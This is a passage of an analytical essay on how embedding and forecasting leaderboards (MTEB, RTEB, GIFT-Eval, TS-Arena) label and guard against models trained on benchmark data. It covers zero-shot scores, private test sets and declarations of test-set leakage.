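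Weller accepted that readers might be confused if OpenAI's models were missing, but thought the leaderboard was so widely used that the maintainers had a chance to change how the field trained its models. Weller wrote that even people who built embedding models in industry agreed that everyone was overfitting to MTEB. With a zero-shot default, they could stop overfitting and keep their place on the page visitors see first.

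The disagreement was largely about whether developers depended more on MTEB or MTEB depended more on their models. Weller hoped a strict default would push developers to disclose, which it would if they needed to appear on MTEB. Enevoldsen feared it would drive readers away, as it would if they cared more about seeing well-known models than about where they saw them. Nobody in the discussion gave the number of undisclosed models in each benchmark, which would have helped to show how empty the table would be.

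Weller also suggested, as a compromise, that companies certify that they had not trained or validated on MTEB's data. Most could not say what they had trained on, but they might be willing to certify this much, and the maintainers could take the major organisations at their word. Enevoldsen agreed that a statement such as "we are zero-shot on these benchmarks" would be easier to get than a list of training datasets. It would reveal little, except that any benchmark a company left out was probably in its training data. The proposal closely resembled the field that the maintainers had recently replaced, with its list of zero-shot benchmarks and its assumption that all other models were exposed. It would have reduced the number of undisclosed models without exposing trade secrets, but outsiders could not have checked a certificate any better than a list.

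Enevoldsen noticed that none of the three views had a place for a model trained on the test set, and sketched another set of symbols: a cross for training on the training split, a warning sign for test-set leakage and a question mark for undisclosed data. Readers could then have responded differently to each case, for example by asking the developer about undisclosed data or disregarding a score affected by leakage. Enevoldsen was willing to accept the strict default if the table also had a column of symbols.

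Weller had asked to hear from the developers whose models the change would affect most, and tagged several of them. Luke Merrick, a developer of the Arctic Embed models, replied that it was frustrating that many of the top retrieval models had, according to their developers, trained on the training sets of nearly half the datasets in the benchmark. Merrick said there was no way to know whether these models were better or had only overfitted, and that Merrick's team had seen signs of overfitting in competing multilingual models. A model that had trained on half the datasets would have a z of about 50%.

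Merrick took no side on the default view but made other suggestions. One was a separate benchmark, certified as zero-shot, with its own tab on the leaderboard. This would leave the existing table alone, which mattered to Merrick because the MTEB software changed so often that the team had to relearn how to run it every couple of months. Merrick also suggested keeping the test data private, as the maintainers later did for part of RTEB. Merrick called this the best solution for anyone who really wanted to avoid overfitting.

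Merrick also praised the paper on Google's embedding model Gecko, which reported results for a "zero shot" variant of the model. If a developer trains two versions of a model, one with the benchmark's training data and one without, and otherwise treats them alike, the difference between their scores is the gain from in-domain training, which z doesn't measure. However, the developer has to pay to train a second model, and the maintainers can't do this on the developer's behalf.

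x-tabdeveloping built all three views, added the symbols and made the soft view the default. Weller still preferred the strict one but agreed to continue the discussion elsewhere. Enevoldsen merged the change on 8 January 2025, two days after Weller's first objection, and said that the maintainers were more than willing to change the default.

### Why the first version failed

The default view now showed only models with a z of 100% and models whose developers had not said what they trained on. It hid every model with a known z below 100%, including e5-mistral-7b-instruct on the English benchmark, because its developers had declared training on about 5% of the datasets. If they had declared nothing, the model would have stayed in the table with a warning sign.

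Chung and colleagues report that community members quickly pointed out that the filter penalised transparency, because it hid strong models whose developers had disclosed their training data. The maintainers concluded that the filter was too restrictive.

Two features of the rule together caused the problem. First, it hid any model whose developer declared using even one of the benchmark's datasets, so declaring 1 of 40 had the same result as declaring 20. Enevoldsen's examples may have made this easy to overlook, since FineTuneOnTrain represented every model with declared exposure, and nobody in the pull request mentioned a model with only a little. Second, the rule kept models in the default view if the field was blank, so a developer who had used any of the datasets could stay there only by leaving it blank.

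Weller had warned about the second feature, and the strict view would have fixed it by also hiding models with undisclosed training data. But it would have kept the threshold, so e5-mistral-7b-instruct would still have been hidden, and OpenAI's and Cohere's models would have been hidden too. Developers who were honest about their training data would no longer have been at a disadvantage to those who disclosed nothing, but they wouldn't have regained their place on the leaderboard. Chung and colleagues report a complaint that strong models were disappearing, and the strict view would have hidden more of them.

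The maintainers could instead have lowered the threshold and shown every model with a z of, say, 90% or more. This would have brought back e5-mistral-7b-instruct, but any cut-off is arbitrary because z depends so much on the choice of benchmark. Developers whose models fell just below the cut-off would also have had a reason not to report a dataset they had trained on.

The warning sign on models with undisclosed training data was meant to compensate for including them in the table. It could have worked if readers had assumed the worst about every developer who stayed silent, an effect that economists call unravelling. But Enevoldsen was willing to recommend OpenAI's models, which suggests that informed readers did not assume the worst.

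Chung and colleagues refer readers to two public discussions in the project's repository. Discussion 2119 contains feedback on the initial version and its filter, and discussion 2351 covers the definition of zero-shot. GitHub numbers such items in sequence, and both numbers are higher than 1710, so the maintainers were still discussing what "zero-shot" should mean after they had built a filter based on it.

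### The label and the plot of scores against exposure

The maintainers replaced the filter with what Chung and colleagues call a more granular approach. Models with declared exposure returned to the table, and readers could use the zero-shot score to interpret their results. The filter had excluded models with scores of 95% and 50% alike, but readers could now tell them apart. The developer of a lightly exposed model could disclose the exposure and lose only a few percentage points in the zero-shot column.

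The label also shows how common exposure is among the top-ranked models. Chung and colleagues plotted each model's mean score on the original English benchmark against its z. They conclude that the highest-ranking models "achieve their scores by training on benchmark tasks", and that lower-scoring models might generalise better to unfamiliar data. This agrees with Merrick's complaint about the top retrieval models.

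The plot supports the first part of that conclusion less firmly than the wording suggests. High scores and low z tend to go together among the leading models, but developers who train on more of the benchmark's datasets may also use larger base models, more computing power or more training data in general, any of which could raise a score independently of familiarity with the datasets. The plot also leaves out undisclosed models, which have no z, and it's unclear whether they would fit the pattern. Pairs of models like Gecko and its zero-shot variant would give better evidence. Still, in-domain training is very likely part of the explanation, since BEIR had already shown search systems doing well on the dataset they trained for and falling behind a keyword formula elsewhere.

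The second part, about generalisation, may be true, but the plot cannot test it because both axes come from the same benchmark. A test would require scores on data that none of the models had trained on.

Many people nevertheless use z to choose between models. The RTEB announcement says that users are often advised to choose a model with a slightly lower benchmark score and a higher zero-shot score. This is a sensible rule of thumb when the benchmark scores are close, but users can't use it to work out how many benchmark points a given difference in z is worth, because that depends on the unknown gain g.

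In a footnote to the same announcement, Hugging Face also reverses the definition of the zero-shot score, describing it as the proportion of the evaluation set that the developer has explicitly stated it trained on. By that definition e5-mistral-7b-instruct would score 5%, and the advice to prefer a higher score would lead readers to the most exposed models. The main text makes sense only with the formula in *Maintaining MTEB*, so the mistake is limited to the footnote. The footnote is right that the score depends on what developers have stated and typically covers only the training split.

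### The rebuilt leaderboard of 2026

In 2026 the maintainers rebuilt the leaderboard, which had become slow as the number of models and benchmarks grew. Solomatin's Hugging Face profile lists an article about the work, *MTEB Leaderboard: From a slow demo to feature-rich leaderboard*. Futurum Group's *Does the New MTEB Leaderboard Set a New Standard for Transparent AI* summarizes the changes, but a language model wrote it and no editor reviewed it, so its details may be unreliable.

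According to this summary, the new leaderboard shows whether a model trained on the benchmark's data or is zero-shot, and readers can inspect the datasets themselves. They can filter by domain, language, task and modality (such as text or images), and pin a few models to compare them. The leaderboard also compares models within size brackets and by running time. The size brackets should make the label more useful, because readers can compare exposure among models of similar size, which removes size as one of the confounders in the plot.

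MTEB's page on Hugging Face also lists an older version, the MTEB Legacy Leaderboard, as still running. Anyone who follows an old link should check which leaderboard they have reached before relying on what it shows about training data.

The project's Python package also still offers filtering, in a form that avoids the main fault of the January 2025 version. With the `zero_shot_on` setting, described in MTEB's documentation, a user names particular tasks and gets back only the models that are zero-shot on them. For example, a company that needs a search model for legal documents could name a few legal datasets. A model trained on two unrelated datasets would pass, although the default filter of January 2025 would have hidden it. The user also decides when to apply the filter, so a model whose developer discloses some exposure no longer disappears from the default page.

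## RTEB: private test data as a check on the label

The zero-shot score depends on what developers declare and does not account for training on similar data from other sources. MTEB's maintainers also released a new version of the English benchmark that leaves out datasets developers often train on. They then launched RTEB, the Retrieval Embedding Benchmark, which adds private datasets so that readers can compare a model's results on public data with its results on data its developer should never have seen. The private scores have since disappeared from the leaderboard, after one developer complained that some participants had access to the data.

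### Dropping the datasets developers train on

*MMTEB* describes how the maintainers cut the original English benchmark from 56 tasks to about 40 to create a version for zero-shot evaluation. They left out datasets such as MS MARCO and Natural Questions because developers frequently use them for fine-tuning. To reduce the computation needed to run the benchmark, they also shrank the document collections and repeatedly removed the task whose scores they could best predict from the models' scores on the other tasks.

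The ranking changed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the old and new benchmarks (1 would mean an identical order). Shrinking the collections alone had left the correlation at 0.97, so most of the change came from the choice of tasks. According to *MMTEB*, three small English models (all-MiniLM-L6, all-MiniLM-L12 and all-mpnet-base) did worse on the new benchmark probably because they had trained on MS MARCO and Natural Questions. This is plausible, but removing only those two datasets would have been a better test, since the maintainers removed about a dozen other tasks at the same time.

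Dropping a dataset from a benchmark works even for models with undisclosed training data, because developers no longer gain points by training on it. But the remaining datasets are all public, so developers can train on those instead. The benchmark was designed to be zero-shot, but e5-mistral-7b-instruct has a zero-shot score of 95% on it, so it is not fully zero-shot for every model.

### The MIRACL and CLEF comparison

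Another way to check for overfitting is to test models on a dataset that few developers have thought of using. In the discussion of x-tabdeveloping's pull request, Merrick described how the Arctic Embed team's paper on its 2.0 models compared results on MIRACL, a popular search benchmark covering 18 languages, with results on CLEF, a little-known one. Rival open-weights models that were competitive on MIRACL were much less competitive on CLEF, which their developers had not used in training. Merrick saw this as a sign of potential overfitting to MIRACL.

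The comparison is suggestive, but the team that made it was comparing its own models with competitors' models. MIRACL and CLEF also differ in their languages and documents, so a model could do worse on CLEF for reasons unrelated to training on MIRACL. The same pattern on several little-used datasets would be more convincing.

CLEF is public too, and it will stop being useful for this purpose if enough people report results on it. Private test data, which Merrick also recommended, should stay useful for longer.

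### How RTEB is meant to reveal overfitting

Hugging Face announced a beta version of RTEB on 1 October 2025, with 20 open datasets and 13 private ones, mostly from law, finance, healthcare and programming. Anyone can download an open dataset's documents, queries and relevance labels (which record the documents that answer each query) and rerun the test. Only the maintainers can run the test on a private dataset, but they publish a description, some statistics and a few sample entries.

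Developers can train on the open datasets or tune a model to them by repeated testing, but they should not be able to do either with the private ones. Hugging Face treats a much lower score on the private data as a sign that the model has overfitted to the open data.

In principle, this check covers much of what the zero-shot score misses, including undeclared training data and training on data closely related to the test. *Evaluating static models on RTEB* notes that it also makes the benchmark harder to "hill-climb" by testing version after version of a model, because the maintainers have to run each test on the private data. MIRACL is among RTEB's open datasets, so the kind of overfitting Merrick suspected would raise a model's open score more than its private one.

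### The published gaps

When RTEB launched, Hugging Face reported that some models scored notably lower on the private data. Octen, which develops embedding models, published more detailed figures when its own model reached first place, giving many models' mean scores on the open and private data. Octen dates that ranking to 12 January 2026 in its model card.

All 18 models with both scores did better on the private data. The table shows 11 of them, with nDCG@10 multiplied by 100. A model with a high open score has less room to improve, so the last column gives each model's gain as a share of the points it was missing on the open data.

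| Model | Open | Private | Gain | Share of missing points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 79.53 | 81.57 | 2.04 | 10% |
| Octen-Embedding-4B | 77.47 | 79.42 | 1.95 | 9% |
| MoD-Embedding | 76.42 | 79.00 | 2.58 | 11% |
| voyage-3-large | 74.34 | 82.77 | 8.43 | 33% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 73.10 | 78.38 | 5.28 | 20% |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 72.18 | 80.75 | 8.57 | 31% |
| jina-embeddings-v4 | 66.52 | 76.64 | 10.12 | 30% |
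| Cohere-embed-v4.0 | 65.34 | 79.43 | 14.09 | 41% |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 58.05 | 66.91 | 8.86 | 21% |
| snowflake-arctic-embed-l-v2.0 | 53.95 | 70.79 | 16.84 | 37% |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 50.90 | 70.91 | 20.01 | 41% |

The private datasets are evidently easier on average, so a model could overfit to the open data and still score higher on the private data. It makes more sense to compare the models' gains with each other. The two Octen models and MoD-Embedding gained only 9–11% of their missing points, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and NV-Embed-v2 gained about 20%, and the other 13 models gained 26–41%.

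Most models scored much higher on the private data than on the open data. Octen's models scored only slightly higher, which suggests that they are unusually well adapted to the open data. Octen argues that its similar scores on the two kinds of data prove that its models do not overfit. That argument would be reasonable if the datasets were equally hard.

Octen made its models by fine-tuning the Qwen3 family, so Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a useful comparison. Octen's 8B model beat it by 6.43 points on the open data and by 3.19 on the private data. The fine-tuning therefore seems to have helped on data that Octen had not seen, but only about half as much as on the open data.

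This doesn't mean that Octen trained on RTEB's datasets. Octen says it generated millions of query-document pairs covering RTEB's four main domains and all 20 of its languages. A developer can do this without using the benchmark's datasets, and the model's zero-shot score would then be 100%. A law firm might want a model trained so heavily on legal searches, but someone with a different kind of document collection could expect too much of it.

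### Other reasons for a gap

The open and private datasets differ in language. Seven of the 13 private datasets are in German, French or Japanese, compared with three of the 20 open ones (MIRACL is multilingual). A model that is weak in German could therefore gain less than others on the private data without having overfitted. One commenter on Hugging Face's announcement noticed that English-only models tended to do worse on the private datasets and multilingual models better. But language cannot explain all the differences, because e5-mistral-7b-instruct has the largest gain in Octen's table and its base model learned mainly from English text.

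The private and open datasets also differ in their tasks. In two of the private datasets, one of French tax cases and one of Japanese laws, the queries are the documents' titles. A title often shares words with the text below it, which makes the right document easier to find. In one of the open datasets, each query describes a legal situation, and the task is to find relevant precedents from India's Supreme Court.

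Some of the private datasets also come from public data. One is a version of TAT-QA, a set of questions about financial tables and text. Another combines FiQA, a public finance dataset, with Stanford's Alpaca and 1,300 pairs written with GPT-3.5. A third is a subset of the CoNaLa programming challenge with questions in Japanese. A model trained on TAT-QA would also have an advantage on the private data, which could hide overfitting on other datasets. Hugging Face names these sources in its descriptions, so a developer could try to raise a private score by training on them.

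Training methods can also affect the gap. *Evaluating static models on RTEB* compares four small models that give each piece of a word a fixed embedding, whatever the surrounding text. Its author did not have the private data, so MTEB's maintainer Kenneth Enevoldsen ran the tests. All four models scored between 13 and 19 points higher on the private data. The two multilingual models were almost level on the open data, at 23.23 and 24.54, but scored 36.63 and 43.73 on the private data. The weaker one had learned to imitate a larger model, and the stronger one had trained directly on pairs of similar sentences. Overfitting to the open datasets is unlikely to explain the difference, because the open scores are so low.

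The maintainers could avoid many of these problems by splitting each dataset at random and publishing only one half. The halves would match in language and difficulty, so a large gap between a model's scores on them would suggest that it had memorised the published examples or that its developer had tuned it to them. But in-domain training would raise both scores and leave little or no gap. Private datasets from different sources can reveal in-domain training, although its effect is then harder to separate from ordinary differences between datasets.

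### Why the private scores disappeared

The comparison also depends on developers not having the private data. Octen complained in MTEB's issue 3902 that some participants did have it. Octen argued that these participants could tune their models to the private tasks and might gain an unfair advantage even without meaning to. It also said, without naming the models or the participants, that some models owed their lead mainly to the private datasets. According to Octen, core members of the MTEB team acknowledged the structural advantage.

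The scores can't show why one model gains more than another on the private data. The first model's developer may have had access to that data, or the second model may have been overfitted to the open data. Octen's models gained less than almost all the others, so Octen had a reason to prefer the first explanation.

Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because people who develop embedding models also help to build the benchmarks. *MMTEB* has co-authors from Jina AI, and the RTEB announcement has an author whose Hugging Face profile lists both Voyage AI and the RTEB organisation. Both companies have models in Octen's table. This does not show that either company had access to the private data or used it, and their models gained 30–34% of the missing points, which is ordinary for the table.

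When they launched RTEB, the maintainers promised not to publish models trained on the private datasets and to test on those datasets only through public channels. Outsiders can't check whether the maintainers have kept this promise. Even if they have, someone who has read the private data still has an advantage, because they know what sort of queries to prepare for.

After Octen's complaint, MTEB's maintainers merged a code change that temporarily removed the private mean from RTEB's summary table. The change also ranks models on the open tasks alone and renames the open mean "Mean (Task)", previously the name for the mean over open and private datasets together. In Octen's table, voyage-3-large has a Mean (Task) of 78.12, but under the new definition it would have 74.34. A reader comparing old and new tables could mistake the lower number for a worse result.

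The leaderboard's page for the benchmark, MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual*, has a note about the missing column. Developers can still open an issue to submit results on the private tasks, but without that column the ranking depends entirely on data anyone can train on, which is the problem the private datasets were supposed to address.

The maintainers could instead have kept the column and labelled the models whose developers had access to the private data. This would have required a reliable record of which developers had seen which data, but readers could still have compared the gaps of the other models. Octen wanted more teams to contribute private datasets, and described a proposal for a multi-party committee to oversee the process. With more contributors, each would know a smaller share of the private data. The maintainers could also exclude a contributor's dataset when scoring that contributor's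 models.

### What secrecy costs

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content (the questions, answers and scoring rules) private but making its design (what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so) public. They base part of their case for secrecy on economic models in which people who do not know exactly how they will be judged spread their effort more widely. They acknowledge that this result depends on the models' assumptions, including whether people respond to a known test by gaming it or by really improving.

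RTEB roughly follows this recommendation, since Hugging Face describes each private dataset without releasing it. However, the dispute was about who had seen the content, and readers cannot learn that from a public description of the design.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from reproducing the private scores or finding errors in the data. For example, the relevance labels in the private German legal dataset come partly from BM25, a keyword-matching formula. Hugging Face warns that this introduces some bias, presumably in favour of models that match keywords, but outside researchers cannot measure it as they could with an open dataset, by checking the labels by hand. Every private result also takes some of the maintainers' time, and *Evaluating static models on RTEB* predicts that keeping the leaderboard up to date will take substantial effort.

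Testing a commercial model can expose the private data to its developer. Truong and colleagues point out that an evaluator using a company's API has to send it the full test input, which the company may log and later train on. They contrast this with the SAT, the American college admission test, where people can memorise only a little of what they see. An embedding company receives the queries and documents but not the relevance labels, because the evaluator compares the embeddings itself. The company could still guess many of the matches, especially where the queries are titles.

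Models with downloadable weights do not create this risk, because the maintainers can run them on their own computers. For other models, the maintainers could limit the damage by replacing the private datasets from time to time, and Hugging Face planned to keep updating both parts of RTEB. But they would have to retest older models on each new set to keep the scores comparable, and testing the commercial models would expose the new data too.

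## GIFT-Eval: a yes-or-no leakage column for forecasting models

GIFT-Eval, Salesforce's leaderboard of forecasting models, uses public test data and asks developers to declare whether they trained on it, whereas RTEB's maintainers tried to keep part of their test data hidden from developers. GIFT-Eval has a yes-or-no column for test-set leakage and a separate zero-shot tag, so its labels distinguish leakage from in-domain training, which MTEB's current records don't do.

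### How GIFT-Eval tests a forecasting model

A time series is a sequence of measurements over time, such as a city's hourly electricity use. Forecasters traditionally fit a separate model to each series. A pretrained forecasting model is instead trained once on a huge collection of series. A user gives it the recent history of a new series, and it predicts the next values without further training. Its main appeal is accuracy on series outside its training data.

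*GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for comparing forecasting models on diverse data. According to Salesforce, it contains 28 datasets with 144,000 series and 177 million data points. Each dataset has training, validation and test splits, and the training split covers an earlier period than the test split. Salesforce also provides a separate pretraining collection that does not overlap with the test data.

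Many datasets appear at several frequencies and forecast lengths, which makes 97 tests in all. The main measure is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides a forecast's average error by the error of a simple rule on the series' past. A typical rule, seasonal naive, repeats the value from the same point in the previous day, week or year. A lower MASE is better. The leaderboard ranks the models on each test and averages the ranks. Developers run the tests themselves and submit the results with a short file that describes the model, including its labels.

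### Two labels and a column for code

The update log in Salesforce AI Research's *GIFT-Eval*, the project's guide on GitHub, dates the additions:

- On 5 August 2025, the maintainers added the "TestData Leakage" column after "multiple requests from independent groups seeking fairer comparisons".
- On 25 August 2025, after further discussion, they added "zero-shot" as a model type.
- On 17 October 2025, they added a column showing whether the developer had published code for rerunning the evaluation.

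A developer must answer Yes in the leakage column if the model's training data overlaps with a test split. Training on GIFT-Eval's own training split does not count as leakage. A model qualifies for the zero-shot tag only if its leakage answer is No and it has not used any GIFT-Eval training split.

| Training data | TestData Leakage | Model type |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated series only | No | Zero-shot |
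| Simulated series and GIFT-Eval's training split | No | Pretrained |
| A public copy of one GIFT-Eval dataset, including the test period | Yes | Pretrained |

Until 25 August, the first two models would have had the same labels. The tag therefore separates models with in-domain training from models with no exposure, and the leakage column separates both from models with test-set leakage.

The yes-or-no column doesn't show how much of the test data a model trained on. A model trained on the test period of one dataset gets the same Yes as one trained on all 28, so readers can't tell which scores to disregard. By contrast, fev-bench, another forecasting leaderboard, replaces the scores on the affected tasks.

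The strictest sentence in the guide requires a Yes if the training data includes "any dataset that is part of our test corpus", which could apply even to a developer who downloads a public copy and deletes the test period. People seem to read the rule more loosely. *Chronos-2* (2025), Amazon's paper on a forecasting model, reports some overlap with the training portions of GIFT-Eval's datasets but none with the test portions. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats the model as free of test leakage.

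The code column is useful because the score files do not record settings such as how much history a model received, as Sikder and Pillutla (2026) point out in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*. When they cut the history to 512 steps for four open models, the errors of two rose by 15.3%, more than the 11.8% gap between first and tenth place. Other people can check these settings in published code but, as at MTEB, they cannot use it to check the declaration about training data.

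### How leakage affects a model's place

idevede, in *ADD tempo ensemble*, tried to add a model using an outdated copy of the leaderboard's code. The automatic comparison with the live version shows how the software sorted the main table in about September 2025. Models marked No came first, then models marked Yes, then models marked N/A, with MASE rank deciding the order within each group. Readers could also filter by the answer.

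GIFT-Eval labelled leaking models and also penalised them. They stayed in the table but ranked below every model marked No, even less accurate ones. If N/A means that the developer gave no answer, the order also avoided the main fault of MTEB's first filter, because models whose developers disclosed nothing ranked below those whose developers admitted leakage. A developer could still raise a leaking model's rank by wrongly answering No.

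Sikder and Pillutla examined the leaderboard as it stood on 7 September 2026. Of 130 registered entries, 17 declared leakage, and none of those was in the top ten. If the leaderboard still used its 2025 sort order, they could not have ranked that high whatever their scores. Some are also old and weak. *Don't Learn the Shape* (2026) reports that two of them, Lag-Llama and the first version of Google's TimesFM, had larger errors than the seasonal naive rule. Their absence from the top ten is therefore no evidence that leakage doesn't help.

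All ten leading entries were "agentic", meaning they select or combine several forecasting models for each series. The model-type field takes only one value, so an agentic entry cannot also be tagged zero-shot. Readers of the top ten can see whether a developer declared test-set leakage, but not whether the system benefits from in-domain training.

The guide also doesn't explain how to answer the leakage question for such a system. The system's developer may not have trained any models, but one of the models it calls may have been trained on test data. Merged models caused a similar problem on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where users could at least try to trace which models had been merged. On GIFT-Eval, nine of the top ten entries had no published replication code, compared with 55 of all 130 entries. By 13 November 2026, the table had grown to 170 entries.

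Keeping leaking models in the table can also change the order of the models above them. A model's average rank depends on which other models are in the table, so adding one can reverse the order of two others even if neither is rerun. Sikder and Pillutla found that removing one entry from outside the top ten changed the order within the top ten in 28 of 121 cases. A leaking model could therefore change which of two clean models ranks higher, although its label applies only to its own score. Ranking models by the geometric mean of their errors relative to the seasonal naive rule would prevent this, because each model's score would depend only on its own forecasts.

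### How developers responded

The labels gave developers a reason to submit an unexposed version alongside their main model. One entry that looks like such a version, "ttm-r2-zeroshot", came before the labels. A contributor added this version of IBM's TinyTimeMixer (TTM) to Salesforce's *GIFT-Eval* repository on Hugging Face in about March 2025, judging by the age of other files there. The leaderboard also had a fine-tuned version, so "zeroshot" probably meant only that nobody had tuned this one to each dataset. In the code from about September, the entry is called TTM-R2-Pretrained. The name may have changed because "zero-shot" acquired a stricter meaning on 25 August, but the code does not show when the entry was renamed.

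The timing fits Chronos-2-Synth better. The Chronos-2 paper came out in October 2025, less than two months after the zero-shot tag. It directs readers who want "strictly zero-shot results" to a variant trained only on synthetic data, a distinction that closely matches the leaderboard's. But developers had other reasons to train such models. ForecastPFN's developers had already used synthetic data in 2023, and *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026) studies how well a model can forecast after training only on simulations. The tag may be a better explanation for Chronos-2-Synth's presence on the leaderboard than for Amazon's decision to train it.

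Developers have also begun to claim first place after excluding models with leakage. *Beyond the leaderboard* (Wen, Gifford and colleagues, 2026) reports that their model PatchTST-FM narrowly outperformed FlowState, TimesFM-2.5, TiRex and Chronos-2-Synth among the top zero-shot models without leakage. The claim dates from mid-2026, so the label could have influenced how they framed the result.

PatchTST-FM's lead over TimesFM-2.5 on GIFT-Eval is too small to mean much. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026), the technical paper on PatchTST-FM, reports that its MASE was 0.3% higher than TimesFM-2.5's and its error on a measure of the whole predicted distribution was 1.5% lower, with both differences within the margin of uncertainty. Excluding leaking models makes comparisons on the leaderboard fairer but not more precise. Sikder and Pillutla estimate that its 28 datasets can reliably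 detect only differences of about 6.8 places or more in average rank, whereas neighbours in the top ten were typically 0.91 apart.

The PatchTST-FM paper describes a Zero-shot version and an Extended version. On TIME, a benchmark that neither had trained on, the Extended version's MASE was 1.4% lower than the Zero-shot version's (95% confidence interval 0.5% to 2.5%). If the versions differ mainly in their training data, as the names suggest, the developers had to give up a little accuracy to qualify for the tag. Someone who needs a forecast would probably prefer the Extended version.

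Other researchers have used the label to exclude models. *Don't Learn the Shape* leaves Lag-Llama and the first TimesFM out of its main comparison because they are declared to have leakage, but prints their scores in an appendix. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* took the five leading pretrained models on 9 April 2026 and kept only those that were free of test leakage and publicly available for fine-tuning, which left Chronos-2 (first) and TTM-R3-PT (fifth). Both had been trained on part of GIFT-Eval's training data, and the paper acknowledges that this matters more when comparing different models than when comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version.

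### Overlap that developers may not recognise

To answer the leakage question correctly, a developer has to know which training data overlaps with the tests, and this can be hard to establish. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the datasets behind 22 published forecasting models, in a survey they later extended to January 2026. Of 401 datasets, only 6% had never appeared in any model's pre-training or fine-tuning data. For example, Lag-Llama's developers pre-trained on a dataset of Australian electricity demand that the Chronos and TimesFM teams used as unseen test data.

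The 6% figure means that very few datasets would be clean for all 22 models. It does not mean that any one model trained on the other 94%, and a comparison of two or three models could have many more clean datasets to choose from. But a leaderboard with over 100 entries needs datasets that are clean for nearly every model. The forecasting researcher Hyndman (2026) cites the figure in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* when advising organisations to test models on their own data instead of relying on public leaderboards.

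Datasets also circulate under different names and in altered forms. One collection of electricity data is called "Electricity" in two repositories and "ECL" in a third. Two repositories each have a car-ride dataset from the same year and cite the same source, but one contains Uber rides and the other Lyft rides. Comparing names, as MTEB's formula does, would miss the overlap in the electricity data and report a false one between the car-ride datasets.

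GIFT-Eval's solar data is a harder case. It covers power generation in Alabama at ten-minute, hourly, daily and weekly intervals. The original Chronos was trained on five-minute and hourly solar data from all US states, obtained directly from the original provider. A ten-minute series made from the five-minute Alabama data should closely match the one in GIFT-Eval, although the files are different. The TiRex and Toto teams noticed the overlap and left the solar data out of their training sets as a precaution.

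Researchers disagree about whether a series sampled at another frequency counts as the same data. Meyer and colleagues argue that it does, because the two versions remain highly correlated and a capable model should recognise the same trends in both. The Chronos-2 team also avoided overlap with test data "at any sampling frequency". GIFT-Eval's guide does not mention frequency, so two honest developers with identical training data could give different answers about leakage.

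### Leakage through shared time periods

A model can also learn about a test period from other series, which Meyer and colleagues call indirect leakage. Suppose a developer trains a model on Germany's DAX share index through the crash of early 2020, then tests it on the American S&P 500 over the same months. The model has no S&P 500 data, but it has learned what happened to share prices in that period. In real use it would not have had this information, because the DAX would not have fallen yet.

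They cite an experiment on public transport in Madrid. Rodrigo and Ortiz withheld the metro's passenger numbers and trained a model on bus, road and train traffic. When the training data stopped before the test period, the average error on the metro series was 439.14. When the training data continued through the test period, the error fell to 248.24, a drop of about 43%. The setting was nearly ideal for leakage because almost all the training series were closely related to the test series.

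Meyer and colleagues then tested a more diluted case by training a small model on 484 series, seven of them share indices, and using it to forecast the S&P 500 in 2020. In one version the share data ended in December 2019, and in the other it ended in December 2020. Over ten runs of each, the average error up to 1 May was about 217 for the 2019 version and 190 for the 2020 version, which did better in eight of them. After 1 May, the errors were almost equal, at 108.7 and 108.3. The extra year of data seems to have helped the model forecast the crash, but not share prices in general.

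The average gain was about 12%, far less than in Madrid. Meyer and colleagues expect large commercial models to be more susceptible because these models can memorise more and probably train on more related series. That is plausible, but a larger training set also contains more unrelated series. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the size of the effect in real pretrained models.

The developer of a model with this advantage could truthfully answer No to GIFT-Eval's leakage question and use the zero-shot tag. The tag depends on which datasets the developer used, whereas indirect leakage depends on when the measurements in those datasets were taken. A column for the latest date in the training data would help, but on a benchmark of older data, nearly every recent model would have a date after the test period.

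### Tests on data from after the models' release

Meyer and colleagues conclude that benchmark designers should let developers train on any data, but should test only on data from after all the models being compared were trained. This is easier in forecasting than in most fields, because new measurements arrive all the time.

*TS-Arena* (2025) describes a platform from the same research group that works this way. In each round, a model receives a series up to the present and must submit its forecast before the next value exists. For data measured every 15 minutes, models have about 14 minutes to submit. To fill the leaderboard, the group first simulated rounds for 2025 using 186 energy series and entered each model only from its release date. Chronos-2 had the highest rating (1289), followed by TiRex (1270) and Moirai 2 (1263), but their confidence intervals overlapped widely. The seasonal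 naive rule was rated 922.

Most pretrained models beat the simple seasonal naive rule on data they could not have trained on, although the VisionTS++ models did worse. Chronos-Bolt-base, which is listed on GIFT-Eval with declared leakage, had an average MASE of 0.723 on TS-Arena, compared with 0.975 for seasonal naive over almost the same rounds. A Yes in the leakage column is a reason to distrust a model's GIFT-Eval score, but the model may still forecast well.

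TS-Arena's baselines were all simple rules. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, tested six pretrained models against stronger baselines: four classical methods and three models trained on each dataset. They used data from 1 January 2026 onwards. The table compares the best pretrained model with the best classical method on each group of series.

| Series | Best classical method (MASE) | Best pretrained model (MASE) | Difference in error |
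|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 0.928 | 0.689 | −26% |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 1.499 | 1.073 | −28% |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 0.746 | 0.620 | −17% |
| Weather, hourly | 1.191 | 1.043 | −12% |
| Air quality, hourly | 1.024 | 0.895 | −13% |
| Danish electricity, hourly | 1.045 | 1.155 | +11% |
| Exchange rates, daily | 2.405 | 2.390 | not significant |

Theta, a classical method from 2000, ranked first on electricity, although its lead over the best pretrained models was within the margin of uncertainty. TS-Arena's energy leaderboard did not include Theta, so its results don't show whether the top models there would beat Theta.

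Moghadasi and Ghaderi state that all six pretrained models came out before 2026, but they don't give a release date for TimesFM-3, which had the lowest error on the daily and weekly Wikipedia series. If it came out later, leakage might have affected those two results. The conclusion would hardly change, because TimesFM-2.5, released in September 2025, was almost as accurate, with errors of 0.695 and 1.089.

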